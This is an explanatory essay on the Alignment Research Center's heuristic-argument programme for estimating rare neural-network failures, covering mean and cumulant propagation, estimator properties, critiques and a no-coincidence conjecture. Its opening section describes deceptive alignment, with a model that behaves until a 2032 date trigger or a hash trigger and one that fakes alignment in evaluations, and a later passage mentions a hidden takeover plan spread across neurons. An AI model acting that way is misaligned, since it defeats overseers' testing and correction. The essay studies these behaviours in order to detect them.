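# Heuristic arguments and formal explanation of neural networks: can they certify behaviour without a theory of deep learning?

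## What is a heuristic argument, and why would AI alignment need one?

A heuristic argument gives a quantitative estimate without proving it, and further arguments can overturn that estimate. Mathematicians and physicists use such arguments informally when they have a good idea of an answer but can't prove it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, is trying to formalize these arguments and apply them to neural networks.

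A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. The resulting system works, but its developers cannot say why. ARC would like to calculate from the weights how often such a system would do something catastrophic, including under conditions that no test has reproduced.

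### The limit of testing

Developers ordinarily estimate how often a model fails by sampling, which means running it many times and counting the failures. This works well for common failures. *Low probability estimation*, by the ARC researcher Hilton (2025), uses a billion runs as an illustration. If the model fails once in a million runs, a developer will see about a thousand failures. If it fails once in ten billion, the chance of seeing none is (1 − 10⁻¹⁰) to the power 10⁹, or about 90 per cent. A developer who sees no failures therefore cannot tell whether the model fails this rarely or never fails.

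A failure that rare can still matter, because the rate holds only for the kind of inputs the developer sampled, and Hilton points out that it can rise a lot when the inputs change. He imagines a model that works out what year it is on every input. It behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. No ordinary test before 2032 would reveal the failure, however many the developers ran, and from then on every input would trigger it.

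Hilton's model is a toy case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is being trained or tested but is disposed to act differently later. More training of the same kind does not help, because there is no bad output to penalize, and it could make things worse. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and current director, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that an AI that wanted the widest possible deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations. Training would then reinforce that goal, and further training might make the system smarter without correcting the goal.

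A tester could try faking the date, for example by changing it on all the newspaper articles that the model reads. Hilton doubts that this would fool an intelligent system, because inconsistencies in the altered articles would reveal the test. A cleaner counterexample uses a hash function, which is quick to compute but hard to invert. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, a tester has no quick way to find such an input.

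The check for the year must still be somewhere in the weights, however, and Hilton suggests a way to use this. The developer could randomly fill in the details that might reveal an article as fake, such as the president's name, instead of composing one convincing article from 2032. Nearly all the resulting articles would fail the model's check, but a tiny fraction might pass. Sampling would miss that fraction. An algorithm that examines the network's internals might instead find three neurons that each check one detail, and that the bad output follows when all three fire together. It could then estimate the probability of the bad output without constructing an input that causes it, and the developer could select against models for which that probability is too high.

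Someone in Hilton's audience asked how a developer would come up with a distribution that contains the trigger. Hilton had no complete answer. The developer still has to imagine plausible situations, as in any training against deliberately difficult inputs, but only has to describe a range of situations that includes the trigger, which is easier than finding the trigger itself.

### Proof, sampling and heuristic argument

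The algorithm in Hilton's story needs a way to get from facts about a computation to a number. The options are easier to see in a much simpler problem, finding what fraction of the decimal digits of π are zeros. The example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post published in or before October 2024.

Mathematicians believe that π is normal, which implies that each digit appears one time in ten in the long run, but nobody has proved it, and ARC describes a proof as out of reach. In general, it is hard to prove that something has no structure.

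Sampling is easy by comparison. The first 100 decimals of π contain 8 zeros, which suggests a frequency of 8 per cent. If the digits behave like random ones, the typical error of this estimate is about 3 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of digits halves it. But counting zeros doesn't explain why they occur at that frequency.

The heuristic argument doesn't require computing any digits. Nobody knows of a reason why π should favour one digit over another, so we treat the digits as uniformly random, and the estimate for zero is one in ten. ARC calls this general default the presumption of independence, under which we treat quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to relate them. Unlike a correct proof, such an estimate is defeasible, meaning open to revision when somebody points out new structure. If, hypothetically, a mathematician showed that from some point on every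 seventh digit of π cannot be zero, the estimate would drop to 6/7 of one tenth, or about 8.6 per cent.

Sampling and heuristic estimation can give different answers from the same evidence. Suppose both methods estimate the number of zeros among the first million decimals of pi after examining the first 100, which contain 8 zeros. Sampling scales up the 8 per cent and gives 80,000. The heuristic estimate counts the 8 zeros, keeps its guess of one in ten for the other 999,900 digits, and gives 99,998. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the second kind of estimate mechanistic because it follows from how the computation works and never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which one researcher gives his own view of the programme, applies this rule to every component of a model as well as to the whole. He also admits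 that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

The rule can give answers that look perverse when it is applied to a network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network for which a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output, but which then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Anyone who samples would conclude that the average is about 1. The mechanistic estimate stays very close to 0, because a hundred inputs are a negligible share of all the possible ones, and it changes only when someone gives a reason for the pattern. ARC accepts this result. The developer of the 2032 model goes wrong by inferring its behaviour on untested inputs from its behaviour on tested ones.

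A project supported by ARC illustrates the difficulty of insisting on proof for neural networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on an algorithmic task, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes almost no work. The proofs in between exploit the network's structure, and the best available bound gets weaker as the proof gets shorter. ARC's explanation is that a proof must allow for every way the parts of the network could interact, even where the interaction has nothing to do with the behaviour in question, and must assume the worst each time.

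Suppose researchers studying an image-recognition network find a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve-detecting neuron. To prove anything about the later neuron, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. In a heuristic argument, they may assume there is none until somebody finds one. When ARC approximated the error terms for Gross and colleagues' transformer instead of bounding them, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But a heuristic estimate that misses a real anti-curve detector will be wrong. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for structure, which gives weaker assurance than a proof.

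### Explanations that nobody has to read

In ARC's scheme, the structure comes from an explanation, written π, which is a formal description of how the network is put together. An algorithm called the estimator takes the weights and the explanation and returns a best guess of the quantity in question. For the 2032 model, the explanation would record that three particular neurons jointly cause the bad output, and the estimator would convert this into a probability.

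The explanation does not have to be understandable to people. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC allows it to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. Most interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks, aims instead for a partial account that people can follow.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that networks are more interpretable in that sense than they seem, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He took a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and estimates that about 70 per cent of them have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not convinced that this leads to a guarantee. He suggested that a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could still be part of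 a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. *A Mike's-Eye View* raises much the same concern, that deceptive alignment would lie in how the components interact, so inspecting one neuron at a time would not find it.

There is also a practical argument for giving up on readability. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an older post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers an explanation with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3 has. No human could understand it, but a computer might search for it while the network is being trained. ARC thought that finding an explanation people can understand was likely to be much harder than finding any explanation at all. Nobody can check such an explanation by reading it, so confidence has to come from the estimator and from evidence that its estimates are good.

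### What the programme tries to explain

The question "Why does this network work?" is ambiguous. Christiano's example is GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model that solves randomly generated maths problems at a high rate. The question could mean why this particular network, with these weights, gets so many of them right. A full answer would let someone calculate the success rate from the weights without testing the model, which Christiano says nobody can currently do.

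Explaining why training produces networks that do well on data they have never seen is a different problem, called generalization. An answer would concern training procedures and data in general, regardless of the weights a particular run produces. Why larger networks do better than smaller ones is another separate question. Similarly, a physiologist can explain how a heart pumps without explaining why natural selection produces good hearts, or why whales have bigger hearts than mice.

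ARC's programme tries to explain particular trained networks. Christiano wants to use an explanation of a model's own mechanism to predict how that model will behave on new kinds of input. For example, if the mechanism behind a model's truthful answers includes a check for whether it is in training, one can predict that the answers will get worse after training ends. He classifies research into how training shapes generalization as a separate branch of alignment work, which is promising but liable to fail all at once if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. He does not address why larger networks do better.

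### History of the programme

ARC came to heuristic arguments from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which it set out in 2021. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can only check what they see. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may have predicted that a person will stand in front of the camera, or that somebody will tamper with the camera, and the picture is the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, ARC wanted an account of why the model makes its prediction, and in 2022 it published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a first attempt to define such an account formally. ARC's plan at that stage was to explain a model's normal behaviour and then flag any input on which the behaviour came about in some other way, which is known as mechanistic anomaly detection. In the older post on explaining model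 behaviours, ARC named the search for explanations as the main technical risk, because it had no simple reason to think the search was tractable.

In 2025, ARC narrowed the programme's goal to understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. *Competing with sampling* credits this goal with most of that year's progress. One advantage of the goal is that researchers can see whether an algorithm meets it. ARC also conjectured that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always at least match sampling for the same computing time (the matching sampling principle). By 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View* described anomaly detection as mostly a low priority, and said that nobody had yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

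Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. He had previously led alignment work at OpenAI and been head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In September he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He argues for the programme as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives ARC roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and sees a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

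## How does the presumption of independence become an estimator?

For the digits of π, a guess about single digits was enough. A neural network adds and multiplies a huge number of quantities, so estimating its output requires a rule for combining quantities that may be related. ARC takes its rule from elementary probability. If X and Y are independent, the expected value (average) of their product is the product of their expected values: E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this equation as the default when nobody knows how X and Y are related. For events A and B, the default is that the probability of both happening is the product of their probabilities.

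The three credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in nearly the same form in 2012. They wanted to turn it into an algorithm, with a procedure for cases where the default turns out to be wrong.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are prime numbers two apart, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to estimate how many such pairs there are below one million. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which for one million is about 1 in 14. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold for about 1 number in 191, which gives an estimate of 5,239 pairs.

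But the two events are related. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd half the time rather than a quarter, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Correcting for this multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Every larger prime p contributes a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², slightly below 1. Together, these corrections raise the original estimate by about 32 per cent, to 6,917. The Hardy-Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters in the long run.

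The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from the density of primes, not from correlation. The calculation used the same density for every number up to a million, although primes are more common among small numbers. If we use 1/ln x as the density at each x, the corrected estimate is 8,248, which is within 1 per cent of the true count.

| Consideration added | Estimate with one density throughout | Estimate with density 1/ln x |
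|---|---|---|
| None (independence only) | 5,239 | 6,247 |
| x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | 10,478 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 7,859 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 7,368 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 6,917 | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 | 8,169 |

Such an estimate can be wrong by chance or because it overlooks a relationship. The method predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three there would not be surprising. The method's own probabilities don't allow for an overlooked relationship. For example, the naive argument also predicts 5,239 pairs of primes exactly one apart, and infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

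Overlooked relationships can be much harder to spot than that. Christiano and colleagues apply the method to Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For cubes, the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, and predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million. There are none, an outcome the method gave a probability of about 5 per cent. The estimate leaves out an algebraic identity that builds large solutions out of smaller ones. Every large solution has to arise this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and taking this into account lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.

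They regard this case as unusual. For fourth powers, the method first estimates a 2.8 per cent chance of a solution, and further considerations change the estimate to 2.3, then 1.4, 1.7 and finally 2.2 per cent. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

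An example from physics is more worrying for anybody who wants to estimate rare failures, because presuming independence gives an excellent estimate of the typical outcome but a very poor one of the small remaining bias. Fifteen balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, all moving at the same speed in random directions. The exact state of the table takes 60 numbers to describe, but if we treat the balls as independent, we only have to follow the distribution of one ball's position and velocity, which takes four. The estimated chance that most of the balls are on the left after 20 seconds is extremely close to 50 per cent, and the estimated bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. However, all the balls might start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, on separate tracks, in which case they would never collide and would stay on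 the left. The probability of this shrinks only in proportion to 1/t¹⁵, so after a long enough time it accounts for most of the true bias. The independence estimate leaves this case out because it assumes that every pair of balls has a fresh chance of colliding at each moment.

### From a default to an algorithm

The closest existing thing to what ARC wants is a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof of a mathematical statement is valid. Without a valid proof, it gives no verdict on the statement. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a formal expression Y and a set of arguments and always returns a number, which ARC later writes as G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). With no arguments, the estimator returns a default guess.

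The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument has to settle the estimate. If Alice gives a reason to think a quantity is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine their reasons into one estimate. It doesn't look for arguments itself, just as a proof verifier doesn't look for proofs.

This definition includes sampling, in which a program runs a circuit on random inputs and returns the average result. Christiano and colleagues want something closer to deduction, which reasons from the circuit's structure to its behaviour, but they could not define the difference formally. Banning randomness would not exclude sampling, since a program could choose its test inputs with a fixed formula whose results look random. As a clue to the difference, they point out that sampling works equally well on a circuit deliberately scrambled to make it unreadable.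 Sampling therefore can't reveal much about why the circuit behaves as it does.

### Passing averages through a circuit

Circuits are the simplest setting for seeing how an estimator works. For example, a circuit might take three fair random bits, a, b and c, as inputs. One gate computes z = a AND b, another computes w = a AND c, and the output is z AND w. An AND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so for bits it is the same as multiplication.

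Mean propagation goes through the gates in order and applies the default at each one. It computes an average of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for both z and w, then estimates the average of the output as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct average is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when a, b and c are all 1. The error comes from the last gate, whose two inputs both depend on a.

Covariance measures this error. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is precisely the amount by which the default is off. Covariance propagation therefore carries covariances through the circuit along with averages. When a gate multiplies X by Y, it estimates the covariance of the product with any other quantity L as

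Cov(XY, L) = Cov(X, L)E[Y] + Cov(Y, L)E[X].

In our circuit, this takes four steps:

1. The covariance of a with itself (its variance) is 1/4, as for any fair bit. Different input bits have covariance 0.
2. Since z = ab, Cov(z, a) = 1/4 × 1/2 + 0 = 1/8. Cov(z, c) is 0.
3. Since w = ac, Cov(z, w) = 1/8 × 1/2 + 0 = 1/16.
4. The average of the output is E[z]E[w] + Cov(z, w) = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

The rule for products is exact here, but in general it is another default, which ignores relationships that only show up among three quantities at once. For example, let v be 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Any two of a, b and v are independent, so all their covariances are 0. Someone who knew only the averages and covariances would estimate that all three are 1 in one case out of eight, but this never happens.

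Statisticians describe such relationships with joint cumulants. The cumulant of one quantity is its average, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three quantities it is whatever remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting everything the averages and covariances account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

For a, b and v, this is 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. Each higher cumulant likewise measures what is left after subtracting the contributions of all the smaller groups. This suggests a more general presumption of independence, in which we assume a cumulant is zero until someone gives a reason why it isn't. Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit gate by gate. At each gate, it uses the cumulants of earlier values to compute those involving the new value, and sets any it isn't tracking to zero. Covariance propagation is the special case that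 tracks no cumulants beyond pairs, which amounts to treating the values as jointly Gaussian (following a multidimensional bell curve).

Tracking every cumulant takes a lot of computation, because a circuit with n gates has about n² covariances, and the number of cumulants grows quickly at higher orders. In Christiano and colleagues' algorithm, an argument π is a list of the cumulants worth tracking. To get 1/8 for our circuit, the list must include the variance of a, the covariance of a with z, and the covariance of z with w. Without the covariance of a with z, the estimate falls back to 1/16. The program combines two arguments by merging their lists.

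In 2022 there was little evidence that this works. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, covariances often gave much more reasonable estimates than averages alone and higher cumulants helped further, but they did not report the experiments. They also noted that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no analysis. ARC later refined the method for wide random networks.

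### What a reasonable estimator should satisfy

Since nobody could say what the "right" estimate of a quantity is in general, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that any sensible estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY, for constants a and b, is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
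- **Respect for proofs.** For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X.
- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

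Two of the six properties remain informal because they rely on the terms "irrelevant" and "a reason to think", which lacked precise definitions. The list still rules out some natural estimators. One accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds it has. Suppose A and B are two bits about which nobody can prove anything. The product AB lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2, although the presumption of independence would give 1/4. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the products must add up to 1. The midpoint estimator therefore violates linearity as well.

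Cumulant propagation does much better, satisfying everything on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the argument includes a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but omits the covariance between X and Z. The algorithm sets the missing covariance to 0, so it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although no square can be negative.

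The estimate went wrong because it left out the covariance between X and Z, which both follow Y so closely that they must be related. A better guess for that covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which comes from the least committal distribution that fits the known facts (the maximum entropy distribution). The estimate then becomes 0.42. This repair doesn't extend to higher cumulants. Christiano and colleagues give an example with a single variable whose fourth cumulant is 100, where cumulant propagation estimates the average of a square as −8,485 and no maximum entropy distribution exists. In other examples one exists, but they knew of no efficient way to find it.

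A cruder repair would replace every negative estimate of a square with 0. Christiano and colleagues reject this because it discards the information behind the estimate, and because a simple version of it breaks linearity. Cumulant propagation also produces impossible estimates for some circuits, giving them probabilities below 0 or above 1. This is a problem for a method meant to estimate failure rates very close to 0, where a small error is enough to make the answer meaningless. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and posed finding one as an open problem. Their main open problem was to find an estimator that accepts intuitively sound uses of the presumption of independence without accepting spurious arguments.

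### Arguments chosen to mislead

Unlike a correct proof, which can only help no matter who supplies it, a valid heuristic argument can make an estimate worse, as the table of twin primes shows. With density 1/ln x, the estimate from independence alone is about 1,900 too low. Accounting for the fact that x and x + 2 have the same parity makes it about 4,300 too high. Someone who wanted a high answer could mention parity and omit divisibility by 3.

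Christiano and colleagues did not require every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, and they did not expect even an ideal estimator to achieve this. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof raises the error from 1 to 2.

For some quantities, considering more arguments does not eventually remove the bias. One example is the infinite sum of ±1/x^s over x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where s is between 1/2 and 1 and the signs look random. The sum almost certainly converges to a finite value. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so someone who computes only those can push the estimate as high as they like, and an opponent who computes only negative terms can bring it back down.

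Having the two sides debate doesn't solve this either. Suppose each numerator is 2 with probability one third and −1 otherwise, which still averages zero. The side arguing for a high value gains more from each term it reveals than its opponent does, so if they take turns, the estimate goes to infinity even though the true sum is finite. Even when a quantity has proven limits, the debate may not settle. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but whose estimate the two sides can swing from nearly one limit to nearly the other forever.

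To correct for this, an estimator would need information about how the arguments were chosen. If an advocate has presented the best available case for a high value, the lack of a better case is informative. But the estimator in the 2022 paper receives only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues think the problem is probably confined to badly behaved quantities like these sums. They write that if it affected arbitrary quantities, it would call the entire project into question.

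Cherry-picking could matter in practice, because ARC wants a computer to search for explanations of networks. A search that rewards explanations for making a catastrophe look unlikely would cherry-pick, even if each consideration it found were sound.

### Errors that nobody could predict

An estimator will make errors, but it should not be able to predict them. For example, a forecaster who expects to raise her estimate tomorrow should raise it today. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, released by the Alignment Research Center in 2024, tries to formalize this idea as the principle of unpredictable errors.

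ARC's iterated estimation property says that an estimator should predict that its next estimate will be the same as its current one. ARC illustrates this with the sixth decimal digit of each square root from √101 to √120. Without computing any of them, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the guess for the sum of all twenty is 90. The sixth decimal of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth decimal of √102 is 4, which will bring the estimate back to 90, but until that digit is computed, the estimator should predict that its next estimate will be 90.5. In symbols, if Π′ is some of the arguments in Π, then G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′). A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its errors and estimates it has already taken into account.

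Both properties turned out to be hard to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator's own output, without improving any other estimate. The properties also give little guidance on what the estimator should return for a simple expression, because they concern its estimates of its own output.

ARC then tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average over a family of expressions. This version, called accuracy, requires an estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with particular predictors. For example, the family might be expressions of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers that average zero. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, which anyone who knows c₁ can predict. Linear regression removes such errors by finding the best weights for the available predictors, but a computer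 may not be able to find those weights in a reasonable time.

For one basic problem, an estimator apparently can't combine arguments both efficiently and accurately. The problem is to find the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with average zero, which is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. This sum has 3 terms for four variables and more than 650 million for twenty. A natural argument computes part of the sum, and an estimator should be able to combine several such parts. ARC proved that finding the exact regression weights for combining them would also solve 3SAT, a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm. Estimating the weights by sampling can take exponentially many samples. ARC conjectured that no efficient method can combine these estimates accurately.

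The other test case was the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The row averages alone give an estimate of 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5. The column averages give 12, and the average of the whole matrix gives 12.5. A sensible way to combine these is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-matrix estimate, which gives 10.08. But this combination fails the accuracy test for every natural family of matrices. Regression passes the test, but it can give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries.

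ARC concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalize the principle, but had no better one. It still considered linearity and respect for proofs sound, but knew of estimators that satisfied both and behaved unreasonably. Most of this work dated from 2023. By the time the paper came out, ARC was focusing on modeling the statistical properties of a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes before its output.

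### Are statistics and logic one subject?

These difficulties raise the question of whether a single formalism can cover both statistical guesses and logical deduction. ARC thinks of a heuristic estimator as a generalized proof verifier, and in its 2024 research overview it based its whole plan on heuristic explanations. Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to AI safety from mathematics, objected in a comment on the overview. He thought it was useful to ask which parts of a system one can treat as independent, but he saw no good evidence that a theory of independence would generalize proof or replace interpretability researchers' accounts of particular networks. He compared ARC's position to Stephen Wolfram's belief that cellular automata will explain all of physics. He also wanted more experiments. As far as he knew, nobody at ARC had even a guess about which independence assumptions suit a network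 that recognizes or generates the texture of a cat's fur.

Hilton replied for ARC that this was probably the best critique of its agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and that he could not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the programme in its broadest form, but less so as it became more specific. In hindsight, he thought ARC had focused too much on the most specific version. He still preferred a mathematical approach to one based on stories about what a network is doing, partly because interpretability had done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob answered that, by this standard, Darwin would have got no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

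*steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a later essay, apparently also by Vaintrob, puts the objection more bluntly. Its author left a work trial of about three months at ARC convinced that statistics and logic were "entirely separate". Twin primes happen to involve both, but DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, and nobody concludes that a grand theory must unite chemistry with information theory.

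The essay then withdraws much of this criticism. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded its author that the link lies in what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that a striking regularity has a reason that can be stated. A circuit might always output 0 for a logical reason, such as a last step that outputs 0 whenever the Riemann hypothesis holds over some range of numbers. Another circuit might output more 1s than 0s for a statistical reason, such as having more OR gates than AND gates in its final layer, since on random bits an OR gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time and an AND gate only one quarter. A theory of why circuits behave surprisingly would have to handle both kinds of reason.

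The author still considers twin primes a largely misleading introduction to the subject, and does not expect heuristic arguments to solve problems that are hard for cryptographic reasons. He would like ARC to spend less time on universal questions about logic and more on particular systems.

The change of mind gives a reason to want a unified theory, but doesn't show that one exists. The technical results up to 2024 fit the original objection better, because cumulant propagation handles correlations well but fails where it should respect a proof. A developer who wants to know a particular network's average output may not need a unified theory, as long as the estimate is more accurate than sampling for the same effort. The Alignment Research Center adopted this narrower goal in 2025, and has since reported fairly general methods that compete with sampling on averages of random products, a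 class that includes several estimation tasks.

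## Why expect every striking regularity to have an explanation?

If a network did well for no reason that anybody could state, there would be no explanation to give the estimator, and it could only return its default guess. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano therefore rests ARC's plan on two bets, that all computational phenomena have good explanations and that finding them for neural networks takes a manageable amount of resources. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds.

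Christiano thinks these explanations exist because of the track record of mathematics and physics. Suppose somebody expects a search algorithm to solve 1 per cent of a set of random logic puzzles, and it solves 99 per cent. He claims that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the computation well enough to calculate roughly what the experiment found. Networks such as GPT-5.6 are still the exception, but he attributes this to their size and not to their being a different kind of thing.

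### Why mathematicians believe that π is normal

ARC builds on reasoning that the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). He asks why mathematicians are so confident that π is normal when nobody has even ruled out that every digit is a 0 or a 1 from some point on.

Gowers defends this confidence by arguing that if π favoured some digits, there would have to be a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would produce a bias that showed up clearly within the first million digits. Mathematicians had computed 62.8 trillion digits when he wrote, and had found no sign of bias. He generalizes the claim that a bias would need a reason into the no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. He doesn't prove the principle, but says that a great deal of mathematical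 experience confirms it.

One of Gowers's examples is the number e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…. Someone who calculated it to only twelve decimal places would see twelve 9s and might well conclude that it is a whole number. The 9s appear because the number is the sum of a series that begins with 640320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny. Here a pattern lasts for a long time and then stops, whereas a bias in the digits of π would have to start only after trillions of digits, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for that.

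Not every surprising pattern needs an explanation. Six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π, though the chance of this in random digits is less than one in a thousand. Gowers finds this surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. Many other sequences, such as six 0s or 123456, would have been striking too. He roughly defines a mathematical miracle as something that looked very unlikely beforehand and has a very simple description.

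### ARC's conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It formulated one as a conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. By then ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time, but its confidence in its agenda still rested partly on the conjecture.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes in and returns 3n bits. Neyman suggests building a random one from n² layers. In each layer, the wires go at random into n gates with three wires each, and each gate performs one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. We can call a circuit zero-avoiding if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

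Zero-avoiding circuits should be extremely rare. When n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance that there are none is about 1 in 10^455,000 (in general, roughly e^(−2ⁿ)). There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so we shouldn't expect any of them to be zero-avoiding by luck.

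But some circuits are. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. ARC's conjecture is that every zero-avoiding circuit has some structure like this, and that a short message can point it out. More exactly, there is a checking program that receives a circuit and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

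- For every zero-avoiding circuit, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes the program accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice string makes the program accept.

So the checker must accept every zero-avoiding circuit that comes with the right advice, but it may also accept some circuits that are not zero-avoiding, and in fact it has to. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Leaving those n bits alone raises the chance that the circuit is zero-avoiding to about 37 per cent. The checker can't distinguish the zero-avoiding circuits of this kind from the others, so it should accept them all once the advice identifies the untouched bits.

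The conjecture requires less than proof because it tolerates such mistakes. If the 99 per cent were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short, easily checked proof of this. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false. The 99 per cent version is easier to satisfy because the checker only has to detect that a circuit is non-random in a way that could make it zero-avoiding. It could begin by counting the gates of each type and flagging any circuit with an unusual mix.

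Neyman's choice of property also prevents the checker from succeeding by sampling. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could test for that without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. If a large circuit is not zero-avoiding, sampling won't find the inputs that show this because they are too rare.
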